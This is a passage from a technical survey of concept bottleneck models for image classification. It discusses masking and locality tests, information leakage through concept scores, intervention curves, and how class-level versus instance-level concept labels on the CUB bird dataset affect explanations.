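A more direct test is to hide the body part a concept describes and see whether the concept's score changes. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a standard model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for a picture of a bird. After they removed the bird's head from the picture, the probability was still 82.7%.

One picture could be a fluke, so Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, turned this into a measurement. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine the concept. For each concept, they black out its local region and record how much the concept score changes:

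relevant change = (1/*k*) · Σⱼ | *g*ⱼ(*x* without the region of *j*) − *g*ⱼ(*x*) |

Then they black out regions that belong to other concepts and don't overlap with it, and average the changes in the same way. A grounded model should have a large relevant change and a small irrelevant one. Besides CUB, they used COCO, which has everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects, and artificial pictures with a triangle or a square in each position.

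| Data | Model | Relevant change | Irrelevant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | Standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| COCO | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The first row shows that the test can detect a model that relies on the right part of the image. On CUB, hiding the relevant part made almost no more difference than hiding another part. In one example, the model's prediction for "tail colour" stayed the same when the tail was hidden. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model predicted the colour from the body or head. They got similar results when they filled the hidden region with an average colour instead of black, so the black patches don't seem to be the cause.

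They also looked for the worst case. Here they keep a concept's local region fixed, let an algorithm change everything else in whatever way moves the concept score most, and average the largest change over all concepts:

worst-case change = (1/*k*) · Σⱼ max | *g*ⱼ(*x*′) − *g*ⱼ(*x*) |, over all *x*′ that match *x* in the region of *j*

They call this locality leakage, though it doesn't measure whether class information reaches the prediction. On the artificial shapes, every network had a worst-case change of at least 0.4, and networks with seven layers exceeded 0.9, even though all of them predicted every concept and class correctly. The shape in one position carries no information about the shape in another, so using other positions could not have improved the networks' predictions.

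The tests can give conflicting results for the same model. The standard bottleneck in the first row of the table passes the masking test but has a worst-case change of 1.000, the highest possible. The concept embedding model has a lower worst-case change, 0.724, which Raman and colleagues count as an improvement. But it hardly distinguishes relevant from irrelevant regions in the masking test, which blacks them out. The masking test is more relevant for checking whether an explanation of an ordinary photograph is right. The worst-case test uses pictures that no camera would produce, and matters mainly if somebody may tamper with the input.

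In a further test, Raman and colleagues compared real images that share a concept's label and recorded the largest difference in that concept's score. The difference shrank when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. An attribute-class table is at a disadvantage here because it supplies only one combination per class.

Jeon and colleagues ran a similar test on models that need no concept labels from people. They blacked out a box around the body part and measured how much of the concept score remained. On CUB, the label-free model kept 87% of its score, VLG-CBM 90% and their own model 79%. They don't report what happens when the box covers a different part of the bird, so we can't say how much of their model's 21% drop comes from losing the evidence and how much from the black box itself.

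All these removal tests assume that a concept score should describe what is visible in the image. If "red legs" instead means that birds of this species have red legs, the score should stay high after the legs are removed. This behaviour improves a model's existence score with majority-vote labels but counts as a failure in a removal test. Anyone comparing models therefore has to decide first what the concepts are supposed to mean.

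### Synthetic images with known concepts

With artificial pictures, researchers know exactly which concepts each one contains. Schmalwasser and colleagues used such pictures to find that a post-hoc model's concept scores can be accurate on the example images and much less so on the images it has to classify. They also propose a warning sign for real data without concept labels, based on a known result about learning from one set of images and predicting on another:

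concept error on the task images ≤ concept error on the example images + ½*D* + smaller terms

*D* measures how different the two sets look to the network. Training a simple classifier to tell the sets apart gives an estimate of *D*. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the concept error may be. The formula gives only an upper limit on this error, so a large *D* is a reason to check the concepts by hand, not proof that they are wrong. The formula also assumes that the concept means the same thing in both sets.

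In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built larger synthetic benchmarks because they considered the usual datasets too flawed. They reviewed 123 papers, 72 of which used CUB, and listed noisy labels, missing labels and subjective concepts among CUB's faults. In one of their benchmarks, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot is defined by nine body parts, and the researchers choose the rule that links the parts to the type. They can also make a part hard to see, corrupt its labels or leave it out of the concept list, and then trace an error to its cause.

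The existence score checks only the concepts that an explanation names, so it can't detect when an important one is missing. In one experiment, the shape of a robot's feet helped determine its type. Feet came in ten shapes, but the training data contained only six, which a standard bottleneck model learned as separate concepts. When Skirzyński and colleagues gave the model the correct value for every concept on its list, it correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. Everything in the explanations for these robots was true, but they left out the shape of the feet.

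Their other benchmark consists of completed Sudoku grids, which are valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks contain each digit once. Each of these conditions is a concept. If a model gets each concept wrong independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one error in a grid is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷,

which is 24% for an error rate of 1% and 56% for 3%. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the pictures blurrier, concept accuracy fell by only a few points, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. A concept accuracy in the high nineties can therefore go together with explanations that usually contain a mistake, at least if the explanation lists many concepts.

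Aysel and colleagues call their scores sanity checks and say that they don't directly measure how useful an explanation is. The scores also don't measure whether the prediction follows from the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained a label-free model on the robots, using a vision-language model instead of people to score the concepts. It classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, accuracy fell to 53.6%, little better than guessing. Rounding the model's own scores to yes or no caused a similar drop, so its predictions had depended on information in the exact scores that the named concepts don't express.

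## How do we test whether a prediction depends on the stated concepts?

The robot experiment worked as a test because a concept score can hold more than its concept. An invented example shows how. Crows and ravens both have black wings. Suppose a network gives "black wing" a score of 0.73 for every crow and 0.94 for every raven. Both scores round to "present", so concept accuracy is perfect. But suppose the last layer computes

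raven score − crow score = 10 × (score for "black wing") − 8.35.

The result is −1.05 for crows and +1.05 for ravens, and the model classifies every bird correctly. Its stated reason is "black wing" for both species, although black wings don't distinguish them. The exact score encodes the species, which is a case of leakage.

The code also makes interventions unreliable. Suppose a user sees that a crow's wing is black and accurately corrects the score from 0.73 to 1. The result changes to +1.65, and the model, which had correctly predicted a crow, now predicts a raven.

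Joint training encourages such codes because it penalises them so little. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, scoring a black wing 0.73 for "black" adds 0.31 to the concept loss. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept losses of their joint bird model by 0.01, which reduces this to 0.003. Having to guess between two species adds 0.69. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the same argument about cats and dogs. A network can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, although both animals have both features, and the last layer can then tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

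### Leakage without joint training

Concept scores can carry information beyond the stated concepts even under sequential training, where the class labels never influence the scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a collection of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two concept scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, while the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%.

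The first network's scores depended on how far each image lay from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so they also indicated roughly where the image lay among all the digits. The second network used this information, although nobody had trained the first to encode it. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even with random, meaningless concepts, and the leakage increased as they added more of these concepts.

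Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent yes-or-no properties. The task was to tell whether at least two were present. Someone who knows only two of the properties has to guess when exactly one of them is present, which limits the score for ranking positive cases above negative ones to 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts scored 0.999. Its two concept outputs also carried information about the third property, and either one alone could predict it fairly well.

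Adding a spare, unlabelled score for the missing property did not help much. The spare score didn't reliably learn that property, and the named scores still mixed several properties together. The weights of the last layer also overstated one property's importance in the true rule, which would have misled a user about the task.

### Yes-or-no concepts

Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the last layer removes the simplest ways of encoding extra information in them. The crow and the raven would both get a 1 for "black wing", so the last layer could no longer use the difference between 0.73 and 0.94 to tell them apart. Havasi and colleagues recommend rounded scores, called hard concepts, for this reason.

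However, several yes-or-no answers can together form a code, and ten of them allow 1,024 combinations. If a network wrongly reports a white throat for crows but never for ravens, a last layer trained on its answers can learn to treat that mistake as a sign of a crow. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than they had expected. Independent training gives better protection because the last layer is trained only on correct labels, not on answers that contain the network's characteristic mistakes.

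Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report what these choices cost on CUB. Concept accuracy was 95.6% in all four cases, but species accuracy differed:

| Concepts passed to the last layer | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| Graded scores | 63.9% | 70.8% |

Graded scores helped only when the last layer could adapt to them during training. We would expect this from leakage, but some of the gain may be legitimate. A score of 0.5 for a half-hidden wing reflects uncertainty, and a last layer that takes this uncertainty into account is using the concept as intended.

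Havasi and colleagues blame the lower accuracy of hard concepts on two things, and propose a remedy for each. The concept list may be incomplete, so they add a side channel, a few unnamed yes-or-no properties that the model learns for itself. The model also predicts each concept separately and can't express that fur and scales exclude each other, so they predict the concepts one after another, each in light of the earlier ones. A user who needs a full explanation can switch off the side channel by averaging over its likely values given the named concepts. Comparing predictions with and without it gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

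completeness = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

This is the share of the available information about the class that the concepts contain. At 1, the image adds nothing to them.

### Measuring what leaks

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the scores reveal about the class beyond what the true concept labels already reveal:

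leakage = *I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

With equal numbers of crows and ravens, the label "black wing" leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. The scores in the example remove that uncertainty, so they leak one bit. For real models, Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the labels alone and another on the labels and scores together, then comparing their losses.

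In tests on artificial data with controlled amounts of leaked information, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should. Of the classifiers tested, boosted decision trees gave the most reliable estimates, while random forests often gave negative values, which are impossible for a quantity of information. In a preliminary test on trained joint models, leakage fell as the weight on the concept losses rose.

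The measure cannot detect leakage with class-level labels if every species has a different row in the attribute-class table. The labels alone then identify the species, so *H*(*y* | *c*) is zero and the measured leakage is also zero, whatever the scores contain. To use the measure on birds, researchers need instance-level labels or an attribute list so short that some species share a row.

Comparing one concept at a time avoids this. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two such comparisons. A concept's score leaks information about the task if it contains more information about the class than the concept's label does. It leaks information about another concept if it contains more information about that other concept than the first concept's label does. Aysel's "flies" score leaks information about the task, since it contained more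 information about the animal than the table's column did.

#### Why accurate concepts don't prevent leakage

Leakage is common because the usual training objective doesn't prevent it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that the concept loss rewards a score for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the extreme case, a score or vector could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

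To measure the excess, they gave models only some of the known properties as concepts and held back the rest. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about a held-back property *n* the model's internal scores *z* removed, beyond what the concept labels could explain:

[*H*(*n* | *c*) − *H*(*n* | *c*, *z*)] / *H*(*n*)

Shapes3D contains computer-generated pictures of an object in a room, and MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robot arm. In both, the task was to name the object's shape.

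| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 45.5% | 35.0% | 3.8% |
| Standard bottleneck | 18.1% | 28.1% | 3.8% |
| Concept embedding model | 15.8% | 43.2% | 3.9% |
| Bottleneck with the strongest penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

The model in the last row has an extra loss that pulls each score towards a fixed value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The loss therefore penalises any other variation in the score, including the difference between a crow's 0.73 and a raven's 0.94.

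On Shapes3D, the standard bottleneck predicted every concept and every shape correctly, even though its concepts were properties such as the object's colour, which contain almost no information about shape. Under the strongest penalty, shape accuracy fell to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. The perfect score had depended almost entirely on information from outside the concepts, which could not be detected from either concept accuracy or task accuracy.

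The CUB figures are low for every model, including the one without concepts, so they don't show that bottlenecks trained on bird data don't leak information. The labelled properties may predict most of the held-back ones, leaving little for the scores to add. The strongest penalty lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, a much smaller loss than on the artificial pictures.

A mild penalty raised accuracy slightly, to 78.3%. Galliamov and colleagues also penalised the information that concepts carry about the image, and species accuracy on CUB rose for all seven designs they tried. Such a penalty can also reduce overfitting, so a rise in accuracy does not by itself show that leakage has gone.

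### Accuracy with nonsense concepts

If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall sharply when the concepts are replaced with nonsense. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), using models that learn their concepts from a vision-language model to sort photographs into 100 ImageNet classes. With random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts, or words from an article on Roman law, the models were still more than 85% accurate, compared with 91.3% for a classifier trained directly on the same image features.

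The explanation is short. These models compute the concept scores as *W*₁*e*, where *e* is the list of image features, and the class scores as *W*₂(*W*₁*e*). Two linear steps in a row amount to one:

*W*₂(*W*₁*e*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*e* = *We*

With enough concepts, *W* can be any linear classifier, which is also why the random directions of Schmalwasser and colleagues did so well. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 features produced by ResNet-50, the image network in this experiment.

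This makes accuracy figures hard to compare when one model uses five concepts for a decision and another uses thousands. The VLG-CBM paper proposes counting the concepts with a non-zero weight for each class, averaging over the classes, and comparing models at the same average, such as five concepts per class. Random strings are much less useful under such a limit, because it usually takes many random measurements together to identify a class. The limit doesn't rule out leakage, though, since the crow and raven code needs only one concept.

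Tapli and colleagues instead added a non-linear step to the part of the model that computes the concepts, so that the two layers no longer merge into one. With this change, replacing the concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. But the model reached 85.5% with sensible concepts, so it must still have classified about 60% of the photographs correctly with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing.

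They also propose checking a concept list before training by measuring how selectively the vision-language model matches concepts to images. They take the 100 best-matching concepts for each image, turn the match scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is about 4.6 if all 100 match equally well and lower if a few stand out. For the ImageNet classes, sensible concepts averaged 3.66 and Roman law terms 4.50. For the birds, CUB's own attributes averaged 4.31 and Roman law terms 4.49. The model was evidently only a little more selective in matching bird attributes to bird photographs than in matching legal terms to them, which is a reason for caution about using such a model to supply bird labels.

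### Intervention curves

An intervention tests dependence directly by changing a concept and observing how the prediction changes, if at all. Researchers usually correct one concept or one group of related concepts at a time and plot accuracy against the number corrected. Koh and colleagues introduced these curves for the knee x-rays and the birds. Corrections improved accuracy substantially, and the trade-off between accuracy with and without corrections differed among training schemes. Independent training has an advantage once corrections begin because its last layer has learned from the same kind of values that a user enters.

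A rising curve shows that the last layer responds sensibly to the concepts, but not that the scores meant anything before the user replaced them. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but with a loss that rewarded correct predictions after someone overwrote 22 chosen units with concept labels. Its curve also rose, though those units tracked the concepts less well than a bottleneck's scores do. Class-level labels make a rising curve even easier to get, because the simulated user ends up entering the species' row from the table.

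A curve may be flat because the concept scores were already right or because the last layer gets its information elsewhere. Comparing the curve with concept accuracy helps to distinguish these causes. If many scores were wrong and correcting them changes nothing, the prediction did not depend on them.

The clearest sign of a problem is accuracy that falls as concepts are corrected, because it means that true information made the predictions worse. Almudévar and colleagues found that the error of standard bottlenecks could increase as they corrected more concepts, and they attribute this to leaked information that the corrections overwrote. They reached similar conclusions whether they corrected the least certain concepts first or used a random order. On Animals with Attributes 2, where they had measured little excess information in any model, all the models responded to corrections in nearly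 the same way.

The order of corrections still matters to a user who stops early. Starting with the concepts that are most informative about the class makes the curve steeper, as in the ranking by Chen and colleagues. Some orders can also take the user through a stretch where her corrections do harm, which an average over many orders tends to hide.

### When leakage may be harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embedding models, argues that the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On CUB, an independently trained bottleneck with only 22 concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, whose last layer received the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, identified 73.3%. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well.

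The argument concedes that leakage can ruin interventions, and several leaky models did have flat or falling curves on this short list. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid model with concept scores *ĉ* and unnamed numbers *z*, they are:

- sufficiency: *I*(*y*; *z* | *c*) ≈ *I*(*y*; *x* | *c*)
- localisation: *I*(*y*; *ĉ*ⱼ | *z*, other scores) ≈ *I*(*y*; *c*ⱼ | other concepts)

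The first requires the unnamed numbers to contain all the information about the class that the concepts leave out. The second requires each concept's contribution to stay in its own score, where a user can change it. In the crow and raven example, correcting the score for "black wing" erases the clue that separates the species, because the clue is stored in that score. A benign model would store the clue in the unnamed numbers, so the correction would not erase it.

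Training can encourage this with an extra loss, the class loss after replacing every concept score with its label:

*T*(*f*(*c*, *z*), *y*)

With this loss, the hybrid's curve rose, and its last layer used concepts much as the independent model did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, the hybrid and the independent model shared 2.0.

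The overlap is less reassuring than it looks, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid classified 73.3% of the birds correctly and the independent model 47.6%, so the hybrid was right and the independent model wrong on at least a quarter of them. For those birds, the 22 concepts are a doubtful explanation of the hybrid's prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model can't explain more than its concepts cover either. A strict model's concepts may indeed leave out much about the bird, but they account for the model's whole prediction, even a wrong one, and someone auditing the model may care about that more than about accuracy.

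#### Corrections that stop halfway

The extra loss covers only the case where a user has corrected every concept, which hardly anyone will do. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the average class loss above its value before any correction.

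They prove that the two conditions for benign leakage don't prevent harm. Corrections can raise the loss by any amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes. This can happen because the last layer may have learned to compensate for the network's mistakes. Suppose a model always gets "black wing" wrong in photographs taken at dusk, and one of the unnamed numbers is high only in those photographs. The last layer can learn to reverse the score whenever that number is high. If a user then corrects the score in a dusk photograph, the layer reverses her correction.

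On CUB, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 different lists of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the loss for full correction, the average harm at the end disappeared, yet 91.2% of the orders passed through a harmful stage on the way. They then added a second loss that penalises every single correction that makes matters worse:

max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

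This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and the average size of the worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm, even a harm of 0.0054 lowers the probability of the right species by only about 0.5% of its value. But these are averages over many photographs, and a correction that is harmless on average can still turn an individual prediction from right to wrong.

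Corrections did harm more often when the concept list left out more of what determines the species. Labelling errors may also have caused some of the harm. These experiments used CUB's labels for individual photographs, each from a single crowdworker, so a "correction" will sometimes have replaced a correct score with a worker's mistake.

Leakage is therefore harmless to interventions only if the extra information survives a correction and the last layer responds properly to the corrected value, even when other scores are still wrong. Even if both conditions hold, the user can't tell from them how much of a prediction the named concepts explain. A hybrid model with a linear last layer could show her this by adding up the contributions of all its unnamed numbers and listing the total next to the contributions of "black wing" and "hooked beak". If that total decides between the crow and the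 raven, she knows the named concepts were not the reason for the choice.

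## Do class-level labels give worse explanations than instance-level labels?

Training on class-level labels does little to make a network base its score for "black wing" on the wing. On CUB, a model trained on class-level labels locates wing and body concepts on the wrong part of the bird more often than the same model trained on instance-level labels. But several faults that researchers first noticed under class-level labels also occur in models trained on accurate instance-level labels.

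### Recognising the species and looking up its concepts

Suppose the attribute-class table gives crows a black wing, a black beak and black legs. A network can learn to predict these three labels by examining the wing, the beak and the legs. It can also recognise a crow by the shape of its head and give all three concepts a high score, which amounts to

*ĉ*(*x*) = *a*(*ŷ*(*x*)),

where *ŷ*(*x*) is the species that the network recognises in image *x* and *a*(*y*) is the table's row for species *y*. If the species is always right, concept accuracy is 100%, although no score depends on the feature it names. The network doesn't have to store the table as such. Its weights only have to turn signs of a crow into high scores for the crow's concepts.

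Training even favours this shortcut, because a crow is still labelled "black legs" when a branch hides its legs, and a network that relied on seeing them would get the label wrong.

Saralajew and colleagues trained a concept embedding model on CUB's class-level labels, rounded its concept scores to yes or no, and compared them with the label table's rows for all 200 species. On average, the rounded scores differed from the nearest row in only 3.9 of the 112 concepts, and that row belonged to the right species 70.5% of the time. Annotators' labels for individual photographs differ from the species' row in about 20 concepts.

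A model that reproduced the annotators' labels perfectly would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% against the table, yet bottleneck models reach 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such models must be predicting typical features that the photographs don't show. That is probably true of many predictions, but a careful observer could score above 82%, because some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, and a majority vote removes many of those.

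### Why the two kinds of label disagree

The two kinds of label disagree on 18% of image–concept pairs. Hidden parts, differences within a species and annotators' mistakes all contribute. In about 65% of the disagreements (about 12% of all pairs), the annotator marked a feature that the table lists as absent. In the rest (about 6% of all pairs), the table lists a feature that the annotator didn't mark, such as the floating guillemot's red legs, which the annotator can't see. However, the table has far fewer "present" entries than "absent" ones, so a "present" entry may still be more likely to be wrong than an "absent" one.

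Hidden parts also seem to explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Annotators recorded how certain they were on a four-step scale, with the lowest step for features they could not see. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the highest-certainty labels, a little over half, agreement rose from 82% to just 84%. If hidden parts caused most of the disagreement, removing those labels should have made a larger difference. Most of the remaining disagreement must come from variation within species or from annotators who were certain but wrong. With one annotator per photograph, we can't tell these two apart.

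Visibility does matter for some concepts. Saralajew and colleagues found the lowest agreement on concepts that are often hard to see, such as details of the tail, and higher agreement on overall colour and size.

### Accuracy under each kind of label

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the bird in a photograph from its instance-level concept labels alone. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing, and three different types of classifier gave similar results. Keeping only the most certain labels made the result worse. They left class-level labels out of this test because each species has its own row of labels, so a classifier could have named every bird by looking up the row.

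A model whose scores contained only what the annotators recorded should therefore be right about 37% of the time. This is a rough reference point rather than an upper limit, because better labels would support a higher figure and a photograph can show degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained two kinds of model jointly on each kind of label. They also trained a separate linear classifier on the concept scores alone to measure how much information the scores contain about the species.

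| Model | Labels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy from scores alone | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | Class-level | 94.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Standard bottleneck | Instance-level | 80.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model | Class-level | 94.9% | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding model | Instance-level | 79.8% | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

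Instance-level labels lowered species accuracy by 14 percentage points for the standard bottleneck and by 9 for the concept embedding model. However, the scores still contained information beyond what the labels express. The standard bottleneck's scores identified the species of 57% of the birds, well above 37.5%.

The concepts listed by the concept embedding model explained its predictions less well with instance-level labels than with class-level labels. The model predicted species more accurately than was possible from the concept scores alone, by 7 percentage points with class-level labels and 15 with instance-level labels. A classifier trained on the model's concept vectors closed this gap, so the extra information was in the vectors, which users don't see.

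Rounding the scores is a common defence against leakage, but under class-level labels it removed almost none of it, because the rounded scores still reproduce a species' row of labels. A model can therefore base its predictions entirely on yes-or-no concepts while those concepts serve mainly as a code for the species.

### Limiting each concept to a small patch

If concept scores contain information about the species because the network recognises the whole bird, limiting how much of the bird each score can use should help. Saralajew and colleagues did this with BagNet, an image network that computes each feature from a small square of the picture. Every concept had its own features, and its score was the best match anywhere in the image. They trained these models only on class-level concept labels, using images 224 pixels wide, and then trained a linear classifier on the resulting scores.

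| Area each feature can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Moving to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Most of the information about the species evidently came from a wider view of the bird than a single patch offers. Concept predictions get worse with smaller patches, because a 9-pixel patch can't contain the shape of a wing.

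The result for 33-pixel patches is close to the 37.5% that the annotators' labels support, and Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that they have blocked the main ways information about the species enters the scores. The match may be partly luck, because the same model trained on instance-level labels reached only 25% and, as they acknowledge, BagNet differs from ResNet-50 in more than patch size.

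Two other design choices lowered concept accuracy. Joint training of the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%, because training on the class labels made the scores match the concepts less closely. Making all concepts share one set of features lowered concept accuracy to 77%.

The usual way of computing a score causes a further problem. If *g* is the list of image features and *w*ⱼ the list of weights for concept *j*, the score is

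*s*ⱼ = ‖*w*ⱼ‖ · ‖*g*‖ · cos θⱼ,

where θⱼ is the angle between the two. The angle shows how well the image matches the concept, but an image with large features overall gets more extreme scores for many concepts at once. In a standard bottleneck model, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. When Saralajew and colleagues removed them and used the angle alone, species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy barely moved, from 82.8% to 81.6%. None of this depends on who labelled what, so a change of labels alone would not remove it.

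### Which part of the bird the scores use

The 33-pixel model also allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of label, because each concept score comes from one patch whose position is known. Saralajew and colleagues trained the model once with class-level labels and once with instance-level labels, using the same photographs and 112 concepts. They counted a concept as correctly located if the centre of its patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part. They tested only concepts that the annotator had marked as present with reasonable certainty and the model had also predicted, and only when the body part was visible.

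| Body part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| All concepts | 42% | 48% |

With class-level labels, the model used the head as evidence for concepts all over the bird. The head is the most distinctive part of many species, so it is the easiest part to use to identify the species, which determines all the concept labels. This also explains the 80% for head concepts in the first line. A model that always pointed to the head would score close to 100% on those concepts, so the fall to 59% with instance-level labels doesn't mean that these labels make explanations of head concepts worse.

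Instance-level labels more than doubled the share of body concepts located correctly and nearly doubled the share for wings, but made little difference for tails and legs. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so 8% for tails and 4% for legs are about what random positions would achieve.

A stricter test compared concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as a white throat and a white belly. It measured how often a concept's patch was closer to its own part than to the other one. This happened 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing, so the model could hardly separate such concepts with either type of label.

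This is the best evidence that class-level labels themselves make explanations worse, because the photographs, concepts and network stayed the same. The instance-level labels came from single annotators and were noisier, which put them at a disadvantage. Cleaner ones might have widened the gap.

#### Blurring the evidence

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that each concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. For the 33-pixel model, whose scores range from −1 to 1, the average drop was 0.44. Blurring a random region lowered the score by 0.08, while blurring an unrelated body part lowered it by 0.28. The scores therefore depended on the bird, but only partly on the correct body part. Scores for head concepts fell by 0.76 when the head was blurred, whereas scores for other concepts fell by 0.14 when their own body part was blurred.

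Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept embedding model's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, by 0.034, and blurring a random region lowered them by half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of the change.

Both models in this test were trained on class-level labels, so the test shows how badly their scores can fail, but not whether instance-level labels would have prevented the failure.

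### Concepts that always occur together

Researchers had noticed misplaced concepts on CUB years before this audit. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues drew saliency maps for single concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) describes a photograph of a Bewick's wren for which "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had nearly identical maps and scores, with both scores above 0.99. Both studies used class-level labels for birds, so they could not establish whether the labels, the birds or the models caused the problem.

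In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues looked for the cause. They made 10,000 pictures of three playing cards each. The concepts were the 52 cards, and the class was the poker hand that the three cards formed. When the cards varied freely, about 70% to 80% of the positive evidence in a card's saliency map fell on that card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what it would be if the evidence were spread evenly over the three cards. An unmodified bottleneck model can therefore learn to use the right region without being given each concept's location.

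Furby and colleagues then made a class-level version with only 11 cards and six hands, in which each hand always had the same three cards. Concept accuracy was nearly 100%, but most maps no longer highlighted the right card. The two and the four of hearts, for example, appeared only in the straight flush and always together, so the model could not learn from the training data which was which. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appeared in two different hands, and their maps highlighted the right cards. But appearing in several hands was not always enough. The five of diamonds appeared in three, yet in pictures of a pair its map highlighted the five of clubs.

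Every label in this version was accurate, because every listed card was visible in every picture of its hand. Labelling each picture separately would have produced the same labels. The failure therefore came from the lack of variety in the pictures, and instance-level labels would not have helped.

#### The same failure with instance-level labels

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, produced the failure with accurate labels for each image. They generated pictures containing two to four solid shapes and controlled how often two of them, a ring and a many-sided ball, occurred together. They tested the models on pictures in which all shapes occurred independently. When the ring and the ball always appeared together in training, the model was right about the ring in 99.5% of the test pictures but about the ball in only 43.1%.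 The model had learned to recognise the ring and used it to predict both shapes.

With plenty of training data, accuracy on the ball began to fall only at a correlation of about 0.9, but with less data it began to fall at lower correlations. An ordinary test set, which has the same correlations as the training set, did not reveal this drop.

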